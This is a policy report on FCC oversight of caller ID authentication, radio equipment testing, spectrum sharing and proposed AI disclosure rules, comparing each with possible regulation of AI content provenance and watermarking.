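In 2020 the FCC made the three ATIS standards the minimum requirement, in the editions current on 31 March of that year. Carriers that came under the rule later had to follow the editions in force at their own deadlines, so the legal minimum differs between carriers. In 2023 the FCC gave one of its bureaus the power to move all carriers to a newer edition after asking for comments. In May 2026 the FCC was still asking whether carriers should have to use the current edition. It kept control of the text and accepted the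 risk that the required edition would become outdated, whereas under the CALM Act ATSC's revisions bind the FCC.

The FCC stayed out of governance. In 2020 it said that it did not yet know what problems might arise and did not need a role. That was reasonable for a new system, but it left the industry's governing body to decide who could sign calls and when to revoke that right.

The FCC spent much more time on the exemptions. Carriers with 100,000 or fewer lines got two extra years, until June 2023. The FCC then moved the deadline up a year for small carriers without their own network connections, because it found them likely to be a source of illegal robocalls. It added duties for carriers that bring in foreign calls, and later for the first carrier to receive an unsigned call from the carrier where the call started. According to the FCC's annual evaluation, two hardship extensions remained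 by December 2025, one for carriers that could not obtain the signing credential and one for small satellite carriers. The signing duty also does not cover older networks or resellers that do not control the necessary equipment.

FCC staff checked the claims for the credential extension and found 338 carriers relying on it. Some 272 of them had given a reason that belonged to a different exemption, and most of the rest had not shown that they had tried to get a credential. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to abolish the extension. The agency can therefore audit paperwork and act on what it finds, although the extension was six years old by then.

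### Official figures

The FCC's own numbers cover complaints, filings and enforcement. It received 906,622 informal complaints about robocalls from 2020 to 2024, a significant decrease according to In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*. Complaints are a rough measure because they depend on people reporting calls. The FCC also expanded call blocking and other measures over the same period, so the decrease can't be credited to signing alone. In November 2025 two trade associations of competing carriers, INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), told the FCC that robocalls remained high although carriers had widely deployed the signing system.

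According to a later FCC order, the agency's first three-year review, in 2022, found that the system worked as designed but that its benefits depended on carriers applying the standards properly. That finding is consistent with almost any result. The FCC's 2026 proposals rely mainly on figures from companies and trade groups for the share of calls that arrive with a signature and the share of signatures that are wrong. Several of those companies sell call-authentication or call-screening services, and they gain if carriers or regulators decide that the present system needs more of these services.

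### What the vendors measure

TransNexus sells signing and robocall-prevention software and publishes monthly figures from hundreds of carriers that use it. It told the FCC that the share of calls arriving with a signature fell from 49 per cent in October 2024 to 38 per cent in September 2025. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* puts the share at 41.7 per cent, made up of 30.1 per cent with an A attestation, 3.3 per cent with a B and 8.3 per cent with a C. More than four years after the deadline, most calls in this sample still reached the receiving carrier without a signature.

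The sample probably understates signing among the largest companies. TNS, which sells call-screening services to carriers, found that 85 per cent of calls between top carriers were signed in 2025, against 17.5 per cent of calls between smaller ones. Because the two companies monitor different networks, neither set of figures gives a reliable national average. Together they suggest a large gap between big and small carriers, which an average would hide.

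Older networks cause much of the loss. The token travels in the set-up message of internet-based networks, and older switching technology has no place for it. If a call crosses one old link between two modern networks, the token is lost and the call reaches the receiving carrier unsigned. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, a summary of responses to the FCC's latest review, counted eight organisations that raised this problem.

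Some of the loss may be deliberate. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* raises the suspicion that certain signers route calls over old links to remove the signatures that identify them. A carrier that did this could truthfully say it had signed every call and still escape the consequences. Trade associations led by ACA International, which represents debt collectors, told the FCC that scammers use the same route to make other carriers less likely to block their calls. But carriers also choose routes because they are cheap, and in 2026 the FCC was still asking what evidence would prove intent.

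A dishonest caller can still have its calls signed. ZipDX, a company that analyses robocall traffic, reported that the originating carrier had signed the call in about 65 per cent of tracebacks, which trace suspected illegal calls back from carrier to carrier. Monthly data in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* show that signed robocalls held mostly steady at all three attestation levels.

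The vendors agree that many robocalls carry the highest rating, A. Numeracle, which sells identity services to businesses that make calls, told the FCC that 48 per cent of illegal calls had an A, as did 93.4 per cent of robocall traffic from the most prolific robocall signers. The credit agency TransUnion, which also sells caller-identity services, gave a figure of 89.4 per cent for calls from the ten worst carriers in a TransNexus ranking. The last two percentages cover only carriers that TransNexus or others had singled out for robocalls, so they are weak evidence about carriers in general. Numeracle's 48 per cent figure is more useful, though it depends on how the company decided which calls were illegal.

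Two other measurements are easier to interpret. The American Bankers Association found that more than half of 12,900 calls illegally displaying the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare companies had an A or B rating. The banks have an interest in stricter rules, but they know which numbers are theirs, so at least the A ratings must have been wrong. TNS looked at calls from invalid numbers, which nobody can have the right to use. In the first half of 2025, certain top carriers gave an A to about 8 per cent of these calls, and smaller carriers gave an A to 57 per cent. An outsider can recognise this error without knowing anything about the customer, so it would suit a routine official test.

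The best-known false rating came from Lingo Telecom. In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo had given an A to 3,978 robocalls that used a spoofed number and an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The signatures were valid, but Lingo had based the rating on its customer's general assurance that it was entitled to the numbers it used.

A call can be correctly rated A and still be fraudulent. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) reported that robocallers were evading the signing rules through the many internet telephone companies with access to numbers. A scammer who gets a real number from a real carrier has not spoofed anything. TNS describes a related fraud that uses SIM boxes, devices that place calls through many mobile SIM cards. The mobile network sees its own customers calling from its own numbers, so it has good reason to rate the calls A. The FCC wrote in October 2025 that authentication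 can reveal a fake number but often does not identify the caller.

The FCC's 2026 notice names vague criteria as the primary cause of the false ratings in one paragraph and dishonest carriers as the main driver in the next. Clearer criteria would help an honest carrier with a reseller problem but do nothing about a carrier that profits from illegal traffic. Numeracle pointed out that carriers earn money from the volume of calls, whatever their quality. ZipDX's data suggest that dishonesty, or at least indifference, is concentrated in a few carriers, with 25 accounting for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it analysed.

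Wrong ratings can also hurt honest callers. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might receive a C and that other carriers might then block them or mark them as spam. A C is supposed to mean only that the signer does not know the caller, but when blocking software treats it as a sign of risk, people whose calls take an unusual route can have legitimate calls blocked.

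### The FCC's response

The FCC's strongest tool is the Robocall Mitigation Database, which it opened in 2021. In it, carriers state whether they have adopted STIR/SHAKEN and how they prevent illegal calls. At first, only carriers with an extension of the STIR/SHAKEN deadline had to file a plan for preventing these calls, but now all carriers must. Carriers may accept calls directly only from carriers listed in the database, so removing a company effectively disconnects it from the American telephone network.

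The FCC used this power sparingly at first and then much more often. On 13 November 2026 it removed eight carriers that had ignored questions about suspected illegal calls, and gave other carriers two days to block their traffic (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). Carriers must answer such questions within 24 hours. The FCC had removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025. It punishes missing paperwork or silence this way more readily than false ratings, because it can prove the first two from its own files.

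The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) describes the work of maintaining the database, which holds over 11,000 filings that carriers must update whenever the facts change. Analysts must review each filing, lawyers must assess compliance, and a supervising lawyer must coordinate enforcement referrals. The FCC adopted a $100 annual fee, which had not taken effect by July 2026. The fees would go to the Treasury, and the FCC could not spend them without an appropriation from Congress.

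The ordinary removal procedure has three steps and gives the carrier 14 days to respond before the last one. For wilful violations, the FCC uses two steps and a ten-day period, which it has proposed to cut to five days. It also asked whether to remove the worst offenders without first letting them respond, and whether to audit filings itself or through a third party. Speed matters because a carrier can send an enormous number of calls in ten days, and some operators try to re-enter the database after removal. But a mistaken removal would also cut off the carrier's innocent customers.

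The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), in force from 18 September 2025, lets a carrier hire another company to do the technical work of signing calls. The carrier must still choose the rating itself and use its own certificate. Otherwise the signature would identify the contractor, and an investigator would learn little about who had vouched for the caller.

For older networks, the FCC has so far only proposed, in April 2025, that carriers authenticate calls some other way. Engineers have already designed several methods, including some that send the token over the internet while the call travels on the old network. Congress allowed such a requirement only when a method has been developed and is reasonably available, and the FCC proposed to conclude that some existing ones qualify. ATIS objected to this use of its documents. In October 2025 it told the FCC that "standards are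 not a proxy for regulations" and that a mandate needs independent legal and factual analysis. The advice was fair, though ATIS's members would also bear the cost of the mandate. A regulator with engineers and a test network could form its own view of which methods work.

In May 2026 the FCC added a much broader set of proposals. Carriers would have to investigate the companies whose calls they accept and refuse business from likely sources of illegal calls. The three ratings would become part of the FCC's own rules, and a customer's general promise, such as the one Lingo accepted, would not justify an A. Carriers could not deliberately choose an old link when a modern one was available, and they would have to block unsigned calls that reach them over internet-based links, except for emergency and some foreign traffic. In September the FCC proposed a scorecard of how well carriers deal with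 illegal robocalls, according to *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (Keith, 2026). The scorecard could give the agency its first regular measurements of performance, if it collects the data itself or checks what others supply.

### Whether industry governance failed

The Governance Authority (STI-GA) can revoke a carrier's signing credential for giving improper ratings. It told FCC staff that the only credentials it had permanently revoked on its own initiative belonged to carriers that failed to pay their fees or supply the revenue data used to calculate them. It had also acted after FCC enforcement orders, and some carriers had corrected their conduct after complaints. STI-GA reported that in 2025 it identified 52 potential removals and carried out only a few. As far as the FCC knows, STI-GA has never suspended or removed a certification authority. It has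 no conflict-of-interest policy for certification authorities that are carriers or share owners with carriers.

This is a poor record for a body that justified its independence by its speed. It is less clearly capture, which requires intent under Carpenter and Moss's test. Verizon and CTIA, the mobile industry's trade association, publicly asked the FCC for more enforcement against carriers that abuse signing. That enforcement would suit them commercially but also serve the public. The FCC suspects that the authority relies too much on formal complaints and forgives too easily, and it asked whether fear of lawsuits or lack of money holds the authority back. Those are ordinary reasons for a private body to avoid confronting the companies that pay its fees. Board members blocking action against their own companies would be evidence of capture, but the FCC did not allege that.

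Drift is easier to see, because the duty to sign stayed in place while the share of calls arriving with a signature fell in TransNexus's sample, and an A-level attestation came to mean less as carriers gave it out freely. The FCC had the legal power to intervene but waited six years after declining a role in governance. Its proposals would now require the authority to vet applicants, exchange information with traceback investigators and report to the FCC every quarter.

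### The comparison with C2PA

Both systems depend on a trust list that an industry body controls. A carrier needs the credential to obtain a certificate, just as a product must join the conformance programme to obtain a C2PA signing certificate. The telephone list has closer links to public authority, because a carrier must have a current revenue filing with the FCC and be listed in its database before it can sign. A carrier that loses its credential can also appeal to the FCC, although none has done so. A provenance law would have to create these links, and it would probably need rules for the certification authorities from the start. The FCC's experience suggests that checking applicants' identities is not enough unless someone also checks what they later sign.

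The most direct parallel between caller ID authentication and AI provenance is that both can produce valid signatures on false statements. With both Lingo's A ratings and the AI-made picture that a Nikon camera signed as its own, the cryptography worked but the statement was wrong. The camera had a technical weakness, whereas a carrier may earn money by ignoring problems with the calls it signs. Marks on AI content could face either problem. A company that sells realistic images to advertisers may lose customers by marking them, and a signer paid by volume may do little checking.

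Regulators might find false AI marks easier to detect than false caller ID attestations. An inspector who orders a picture from an image generator knows that AI made it and can check whether the file is marked as AI-generated. The FCC could run similar tests by opening accounts and placing calls from numbers it does not hold, to see which carriers give those calls an A-level attestation. Determining whether AI made a picture already in circulation is much harder. Telephone numbers have assignment records, and investigators can trace a call back one carrier at a time, but there is no register of real photographs.

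Old telephone links remove the token from a call, much as social networks remove the manifest from a picture. The FCC's rules cover every American carrier in a call's path and forbid intermediate carriers from stripping the token except for narrow technical or security reasons. Even so, fewer than half the calls in TransNexus's sample arrived with a signature at the end of 2025. Pictures pass through foreign websites, messaging apps and screenshots, and no single regulator has authority over all of them. If a mandate bound only AI companies, the share of pictures reaching the public with intact manifests would therefore probably be lower than the share of calls arriving with tokens.

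The comparison fails for unsigned material. The FCC can propose to treat unsigned calls on modern networks as presumptively unlawful because every carrier on those networks must already sign its calls. Most photographs and texts lack provenance data for innocent reasons, including their age, so a platform that blocked unsigned material would remove far more honest material than fake. A call also needs its signature only for the few seconds of call setup, but a picture may circulate for decades. In that time its signer may close down, lose its key or, like the Nikon camera, have its certificate revoked, and the checking software has to handle all of these cases correctly.

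## Radio equipment and shared spectrum: limits set by the FCC, tests run by private bodies

The FCC has controlled radio interference, and employed engineers to do it, since Congress created the agency in 1934. Its limits on radio equipment are numerical, and any good laboratory can test whether a device meets them. The FCC could probably do more of its own testing in this field than in any other it regulates, but private companies run nearly all the tests and issue all the certificates.

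### One device, from the limit to the certificate

Under federal law, a typical Wi-Fi device, such as a doorbell camera that operates at 2.4 gigahertz (GHz), must meet the FCC's rules before anyone can import it or sell it in the United States. Those rules cap the transmitter's power at one watt and limit the stray signals it emits in protected parts of the spectrum, such as those used by satellites. In these protected bands, a stray signal above 960 megahertz may not exceed 500 microvolts per metre, measured three metres away.

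A limit like this needs a test method, because the reading depends on where the engineer puts the antenna and how the receiver is set. The FCC's rules incorporate by reference a method from the American National Standards Institute, whose committee includes industry and government engineers. An engineer puts the camera on a turntable in a shielded room, three metres from a measuring antenna, then rotates the camera and moves the antenna up and down to find the strongest signal and compares it with the limit. A second laboratory following the same steps should get the same result within a known margin of error.

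The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, which needs accreditation from a body that the FCC recognises. The accreditor must reassess the laboratory at least every two years. The FCC (2025) estimates that testing costs $2,000 on average, ranging from $500 for a very simple device to $50,000 for a complex one.

The manufacturer then pays about $1,000 to a telecommunications certification body, a private company that the FCC has recognised to approve equipment. There are 39 such companies, 23 of them in the United States. The certification body checks the test report against the rules, issues the certificate (called a grant) and sends the data to the FCC, which publishes whatever is not confidential. FCC rules require the certification body to accept data from any recognised laboratory and not to repeat tests unnecessarily. It may not waive a rule, take enforcement action, or certify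 equipment where the FCC's requirements are missing or unclear. Most products without a radio transmitter need only the maker's own declaration, and no accredited laboratory has to test them.

The FCC created the private certifiers in 1998, partly to "redirect resources toward enforcement of the rules". It kept issuing some certificates itself until it stopped taking applications and left all grants to the private bodies, a change described in its *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2015).

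The FCC expects about 16,535 applications a year. IB-Lenhardt's *FCC Certification Market 2025* (2026), by a company that owns the busiest certification body, counted 43,131 certifications in the FCC's records for 2025. The numbers probably differ because one product can need several certificates and the FCC's number is a planning estimate. The FCC estimates that applicants pay about $50 million a year for testing and review, while the government spends about $2.7 million. A regulator can run a large testing scheme cheaply if it makes the industry pay, but private certifiers still need the regulator's systems. The certifiers issued only 31 certificates in October 2025, when a government shutdown suspended the FCC's operations.

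The FCC keeps one important part of the technical work. It publishes a list of technologies whose test methods are "not yet mature", and a certification body must consult FCC engineers before approving anything on that list. The engineers examine the test results, ask questions and can demand a sample to test themselves. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), an order adopted in April, gives the number of these reviews in 2025 as 1,202 in one paragraph and about 3,369 in another. It estimates that they typically take two to six weeks.

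### Checks after sale

Certification bodies must also test samples of the products they have approved. The FCC's benchmark is 5 per cent of a body's grants each year. The FCC expects about 1,000 sampling reports annually, which would be 6 per cent of its own estimate of applications but little more than 2 per cent of IB-Lenhardt's count. The FCC itself makes only about 100 surveillance requests.

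According to the FCC's *OET Seeks Comment on Revisions to Post-Market Surveillance Procedures* (2026), most sampled devices go back to the laboratory that tested them for certification, so a laboratory that was careless or too generous the first time checks its own work. The notice, from the FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology, asked whether some samples should go to a different laboratory and whether engineers should test some devices "out of the box" instead of relying on a special test mode from the manufacturer. A test mode makes readings easier to repeat, but it shows how the device behaves when the manufacturer knows that someone is measuring it.

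The FCC has been slow to revise its sampling guidance. The 2022 revision added a template for the annual report. The previous update was in June 2015, according to *KDB 610077 Market Surveillance Overview* (Tannahill, 2022), a presentation by a member of the FCC's laboratory staff.

Some testing companies have asked for closer supervision. SGS, which tests and certifies equipment, recommended that the FCC itself choose which products to audit. In April 2026 the FCC promised to take a more active role, create a confidential channel for reporting violations, and publish significant failures. It declined for now to stop certification bodies from reviewing reports by laboratories with the same owner. That leaves an obvious opportunity for capture, although nobody in the proceeding seems to have shown that certifiers with sister laboratories approve worse products.

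Penalties are hard to apply to foreign manufacturers. In 2024 the FCC proposed the maximum fine against a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras for false statements in its application. The agency complains some foreign companies use the international treaty on serving legal papers to avoid answering for repeated violations.

### Where the tests take place

In 2025 the FCC began to look at who owned the laboratories. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025), an order adopted in May, stated that laboratories in China test about 75 per cent of certified devices. The 2026 order cited figures from Sporton, a testing company that wanted more work for American laboratories. According to Sporton, laboratories in the United States tested 3.6 per cent of devices in 2024, and those in countries with mutual recognition agreements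 (under which each side accepts the other's test results) tested 12.5 per cent.

Before 2014 the FCC had not recognised laboratories in countries without such an agreement. It has since recognised hundreds, and it now describes its rules as ambiguous about whether they allowed this. This looks like drift, because the emission limits and test methods stayed in place while most of the testing moved to places where American law is harder to enforce.

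The 2025 order bars any laboratory, certification body or accreditor if a "prohibited entity" owns 10 per cent or more of it, controls it or directs it. The prohibited entities are foreign adversary governments, including China's, and companies on several US security lists. Every participant must also report shareholders who own 5 per cent or more. The accreditation system could not have checked ownership itself. A2LA, an American accreditor, told the FCC that its assessors are technical experts and do not examine ownership or financial records.

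By April 2026 the FCC had withdrawn, refused or not renewed recognition for 23 laboratories, out of 636 at the time of the 2025 order. It acted because of who owned the laboratories and did not have to show that any measurement was wrong, so the removals are not evidence of whether Chinese laboratories test accurately. One of the FCC's concerns was that a state-owned laboratory could pass a company's unreleased design to a competitor, even if it measured correctly.

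The 2026 order puts new technologies in a faster queue if they are tested in the United States or in countries with reciprocal trade terms. Laboratories and certifiers must disclose how many people work on FCC testing and where. The FCC also asked whether to stop recognising every laboratory in a country without reciprocity, perhaps after a period in which manufacturers using one would pay a fee, such as $20,000. Ending that recognition would affect most of the testing behind American certificates. The FCC concedes that its removals have already reduced the supply of testing, so it cannot quickly end its reliance on outside laboratories.

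### Sharing the 6 GHz band

In some bands, a certified device must also get permission from an automated system before it transmits. In April 2020 the FCC opened the 6 GHz band to Wi-Fi, although utilities, telephone companies and emergency services already used it for microwave links between towers. Wi-Fi equipment may use higher power in 850 of the band's 1,200 megahertz if it first gets permission from a privately run automated frequency coordination system.

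The process has four steps:

1. A Wi-Fi access point sends its location and antenna height to the system.
2. The system finds nearby microwave receivers in the FCC's licence database.
3. It predicts how strong the Wi-Fi signal would be at each receiver and compares the result with the FCC's threshold.
4. It returns the frequencies and power levels that the access point may use. The access point must ask again every day.

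The FCC set the interference-to-noise threshold at −6 decibels, so the Wi-Fi signal reaching a receiver may be no stronger than a quarter of the receiver's own background noise. The FCC also chose the formulas for predicting the signal's strength, with one for the first 30 metres, another up to a kilometre and a terrain model beyond that.

The FCC conditionally approved 13 operators in November 2022. They ran their software on common test cases prepared by industry groups led by the Wi-Fi Alliance, and opened it to a public trial. In February 2024 the FCC approved seven systems for commercial use. Industry's large role in the testing matters less here than it might, because the FCC set the threshold, the formulas and the source of the data, so any competent engineer can check the software's answers by recomputing them. But if a licence record gives the wrong location for a receiver, every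 system will protect the wrong place.

Microwave users fought the part of the FCC's 6 GHz decision that let low-power indoor devices operate without coordination. The FCC relied partly on a CableLabs study of real Wi-Fi use, although cable companies wanted the band. The D.C. Circuit, which had struck down the broadcast flag, upheld the decision on nearly every point in December 2021. The FCC had clear authority over interference, and its engineers could explain why they accepted some studies and rejected others.

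An older sharing scheme at 3.5 GHz also relies on private administrators, whom the FCC approves for five years at a time. The National Law Review reported that the terms of four of the six administrators, including Google and Sony, would expire in January 2025. To renew, an administrator had to certify that it would meet its obligations. The expiry date makes the FCC reconsider each administrator, but the certification gives it little evidence to examine.

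### The dispute over aircraft altimeters

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground, and pilots and automatic landing systems depend on it in poor visibility. Altimeters use frequencies from 4.2 to 4.4 GHz. In early 2020 the FCC decided to license the band from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz for 5G, which left a gap of 220 MHz between the two bands.

Aviation companies sent the FCC laboratory tests of altimeters by a research institute at Texas A&M University. The FCC concluded that the tests did not show that interference was likely in realistic conditions, and that its power limits and the gap between the 5G and altimeter frequencies were enough. In October 2020 RTCA, an organisation that develops technical standards for aviation, published a longer analysis that found a major risk to all types of civil aircraft. RTCA used the most sensitive altimeters in each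 class, assumed unfavourable positions and added a safety margin. The mobile industry's association, CTIA, called the assumptions unrealistic and pointed to 5G networks already operating in other countries.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, tried to have the 5G auction postponed that December. It sent its request to the Commerce Department agency that represents federal spectrum users, but the agency did not pass it to the FCC. The auction went ahead and raised about $81 billion. In December 2021 the FAA restricted landings that depend on altimeters wherever 5G might interfere with them. AT&T and Verizon twice delayed their launch and then limited their transmitters near certain airports. When service began in January 2022, several foreign airlines cancelled flights. The FAA then assessed altimeters model by model, cleared most of the US airline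 fleet within weeks, and later required filters or replacements for weaker models.

The two agencies disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. The FCC wanted evidence that interference was likely, and the FAA wanted evidence that a landing was safe. Each standard suits its agency's usual work, but a worst-case study fails the FCC's standard and still gives the FAA good reason to act. The Commerce Department's laboratory later measured 5G transmitters and found very little emission in the altimeters' band, so the main weakness was in altimeters that could not reject strong signals from outside it. The FCC limits what transmitters emit and the FAA approves altimeters, but neither agency had arranged to test transmitters and altimeters together before the auction.

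### The FCC's engineers

The FCC had 2,122 staff in 1995, according to Media Confidential's *FCC Proposes $416.1 Million Budget for FY 2026* (2025). The FCC's *2027 Budget Estimates to Congress* (2026) shows that staffing since 2000 peaked at 2,015 in 2003, then declined to 1,421 in 2022. After a brief recovery, the number is 1,404 for 2026, and the FCC has requested 1,294 for 2027.

The number of engineers at the FCC also fell, from 310 in 2003 to 280 in 2008, according to *FCC Management* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Their share of the workforce stayed the same, so the FCC was not cutting engineers in particular. But 45 per cent of supervising engineers would be eligible to retire by 2011, and 43 of the 53 engineers hired in 2007 and 2008 were at entry level. An official told GAO that the loss of experienced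 engineers elsewhere in the agency had pushed more work onto the Office of Engineering and Technology. GAO could not tell how much the agency's work had suffered, and three quarters of FCC staff in a 2008 survey thought their workforce had the skills it needed. GAO's main criticism was that the FCC had set no targets for the expertise it wanted and so could not measure its progress.

The Office of Engineering and Technology, which runs the equipment programme, has 71 positions in 2026 and would have 66 in 2027, according to the FCC (2026). The Enforcement Bureau would go from 174 to 161, which fits awkwardly with the 1998 promise to move resources into enforcement. The FCC also expects to use 573 contractors instead of 634. It attributes the staff cuts to retirements and other departures and considers itself "well positioned" to do its work with its remaining staff.

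That may be true of the routine certification work. The FCC estimated in 2025 that inquiries and surveillance requests take engineers about 12,300 hours a year, or roughly six full-time jobs. The new promises on surveillance, reviews of laboratory ownership and published data on processing times will add to that.

### What carries over to AI marking

Private testing works for radio because every laboratory measures the same quantity in nearly the same way. Signed metadata comes closest to having such a shared test, although checking tools gave conflicting results for the Nikon camera. Watermarks have no agreed equivalent of the three-metre test. If a regulator accredited laboratories to test watermarks today, each laboratory would have to invent its own test, and companies could choose the one with the easiest test.

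Even with an agreed test, people who want to remove a watermark will study whatever the regulator publishes and adapt to it, whereas a doorbell camera's stray signals do not adapt to the limit. A watermark could pass every part of the test and fail against a tool released the following week. Guidance that goes seven years without an update, as the FCC's sampling guidance did, would be useless for testing watermarks.

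The FCC's rule for immature technologies would work well for AI provenance. Private certifiers could approve signed metadata under a settled test, and the regulator's own engineers could review watermarks until a test for them exists. That would be expensive at first, because most watermark products would need an official review, and the FCC's reviews of new radio technologies already number in the thousands by its higher count.

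The FCC also has a useful rule for products that change. Under the certification rules, a manufacturer must file again if a modification makes a device perform worse than it did in the original tests, even if it still meets the limit. Software changes that alter a software-defined radio's frequencies or power also need a filing. A similar rule could require an AI company to retest its marks whenever a new version of its model made them harder to detect. AI companies update their models much more often than manufacturers redesign radio devices, so the retest would have to be largely automatic, perhaps using a fixed set of prompts and alterations like the common cases for the 6 GHz software.

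Sampling would need to be more independent than it is for radios. The regulator would choose the samples and send them to a laboratory the company had not hired. This would cost little, because an inspector can generate a thousand pictures for less than a laboratory spends to buy and test one phone.

The altimeter dispute shows the risk of splitting responsibility between regulators. One regulator may supervise the AI companies that add provenance marks, while another supervises the platforms that keep or strip them. The two regulators would need to test the whole path together, from the generator through an upload to the reader's screen, before either declared its own side compliant.

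## AI disclosure at the FCC and the limits of its legal authority

The FCC's radio limits rest on a clear grant of power over interference. It has no such grant for AI-generated content, so since 2024 it has tried to use statutes that Congress wrote for telephone calls, broadcasting and competition between telephone companies. Its one binding decision covers AI voices in robocalls. It has proposed two disclosure rules but adopted neither, and has asked whether it can override state AI laws.

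### AI voices in robocalls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) bans most calls to mobile phones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", unless the recipient has agreed beforehand. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls that Lingo had signed, the FCC announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a caller using an AI voice must have consent, identify itself at the start of the call and give a contact number. State attorneys general and the people called can sue callers who break these rules. Lingo paid $1 million and agreed to check its customers' information more thoroughly.

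In the ruling, the FCC interpreted one word in a statute and set no technical requirements. The interpretation applies whether or not any software can recognise an AI voice, and it does not require callers to mark the audio.

### The proposal on political advertisements

In May 2024 the FCC outlined a disclosure rule for political advertising on radio and television, and in July the commissioners voted 3–2 to propose it. The rule described in the FCC's formal notice would have required broadcasters, and cable and satellite companies that originate programmes, to announce on air when an advertisement contained AI-generated content and to record this in the online files they keep on political advertising. It would have covered advertisements about issues as well as candidates.

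Cooley's *FCC Proposes to Define 'AI-Generated Content' in Proceeding on Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that the agency had never before proposed a definition of the term. The proposed definition covered images, audio and video "generated using computational technology or other machine-based system" that depict a person or an event. Almost all modern video is processed with computational technology, so two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether the definition covers an advertisement with a retouched face or a cleaned-up soundtrack.

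The FCC's proposed rule did not specify a mark, file format or detector. According to the law firm Pillsbury, stations would have asked advertisers whether they had used AI. Like Lingo, which relied on its customer's assurance, stations would have had no way to check the answer, and the person giving it might have had a reason to lie. Pillsbury objected that most state disclosure laws cover only deceptive uses of AI, while the FCC's rule would cover any use, so a station might have to run two different notices. It added that the rule would not apply as universally as an act of Congress.

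Brendan Carr, then a commissioner in the minority, voted against the proposal. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024), he tied it to a Democratic Party campaign to change the rules shortly before an election and urged the FCC to stay within its statutory authority. In October 2024, he did not expect the FCC to adopt the rule before the election, according to *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election* (Neenan, 2024). Carr became chairman in January 2025, and the FCC has not adopted a final rule.

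### The proposal on AI-generated calls

In August 2024 the FCC returned to telephone calls, where its legal authority was firmer. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed defining an AI-generated call as, roughly, an outgoing call or text in which software produces the voice or the words. The definition excluded systems that answer incoming calls, such as a company's automated help line. Callers would have had to disclose AI use at the start of each call and mention AI when asking for consent. People with speech or hearing disabilities could have used artificial voices without getting consent first, and would not have had to prove their disability.

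Anyone can check a recording for a spoken notice. But fraudsters would leave out the notice that honest callers give, so the FCC would need other evidence to find AI calls without one.

The FCC raised detection only in a separate set of questions and proposed no rule on it. It described a Google feature that listens on the user's phone for language typical of scams, and a Microsoft service that does something similar inside a carrier's network. Both look for signs of fraud, so they might not detect an AI voice reading an honest script. A third project, OriginStory, was developing a way to confirm at the moment of recording that a voice is human, then embed a watermark or signature in the audio.

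The FCC asked whether detection tools work in languages other than English, whether they would block legitimate AI calls, and whether analysing what people say on the phone would break wiretapping law. It also asked whether a special tone or icon should accompany the spoken notice, and whether it had "the statutory authority and technical expertise" to remove the barriers to wide use of detection tools.

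The FCC has at least part of the authority it would need to require AI disclosure in telephone calls, because the TCPA lets it set "technical and procedural standards" for systems that transmit artificial or prerecorded voices by telephone. The agency could argue that this covers a required tone or even an audio watermark. A watermark might also survive the older network links that drop caller ID signatures, but those links compress the sound and reduce its frequency range, so a test would have to send watermarked recordings through them.

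The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 survey of robocall measures includes the FCC's February 2024 ruling but no AI disclosure rule. It also describes two pending House bills. One would require robocallers to disclose when they use AI to imitate a human. The other would set modest standards for systems that send AI-generated messages, requiring the message to identify the caller and the system to release the line within five seconds of learning that the recipient has hung up.

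### State AI laws and the December 2025 order

In September 2025 Carr said the FCC was looking at whether it could block "heavy handed" state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). Federal law can override conflicting state law, which is called pre-emption. On 30 September the FCC opened an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks, which Regulatory Oversight, a legal blog, links to Carr's "Build America" programme for faster construction. Among other things, the FCC asked about state and local laws that govern or limit the use of AI.

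The case for pre-emption rests mainly on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC override state laws that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services. Companies urged the FCC to read it broadly enough to cover state AI laws that might interfere with those services, according to the news site PYMNTS. The argument is somewhat persuasive for state laws that restrict the software telephone companies use to route traffic or repair faults.

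The case for pre-emption under Section 253 is much weaker for most state AI laws. In December 2025, 23 attorneys general from both parties told the FCC that their laws cover matters such as rents set by AI, new kinds of scam and automated decisions about individuals. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* quotes their argument that none of these is "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks". State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs Urge FCC to Refrain from Preempting State AI Laws* reports that they also called the inquiry too vague to support a rule under the statute that governs federal rulemaking. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued in a joint filing with two other organisations that Congress had given the FCC no jurisdiction to pre-empt state AI rules (summarised in EPIC, 2026).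 Section 253 also preserves state rules that protect consumers, provided they treat competitors alike. A state law requiring image generators to mark their pictures would fall well outside the section's scope.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump gave the FCC a larger task by signing an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order requires the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt "a Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that pre-empts conflicting state laws. It does not mention a mark, a test or a detection method. A standard for "AI models" may not cover content at all, because it could instead require developers to publish information about how they train and test their systems.

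The order also instructs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling AI companies to disclose information. Any federal disclosure standard would face the same constitutional objection.

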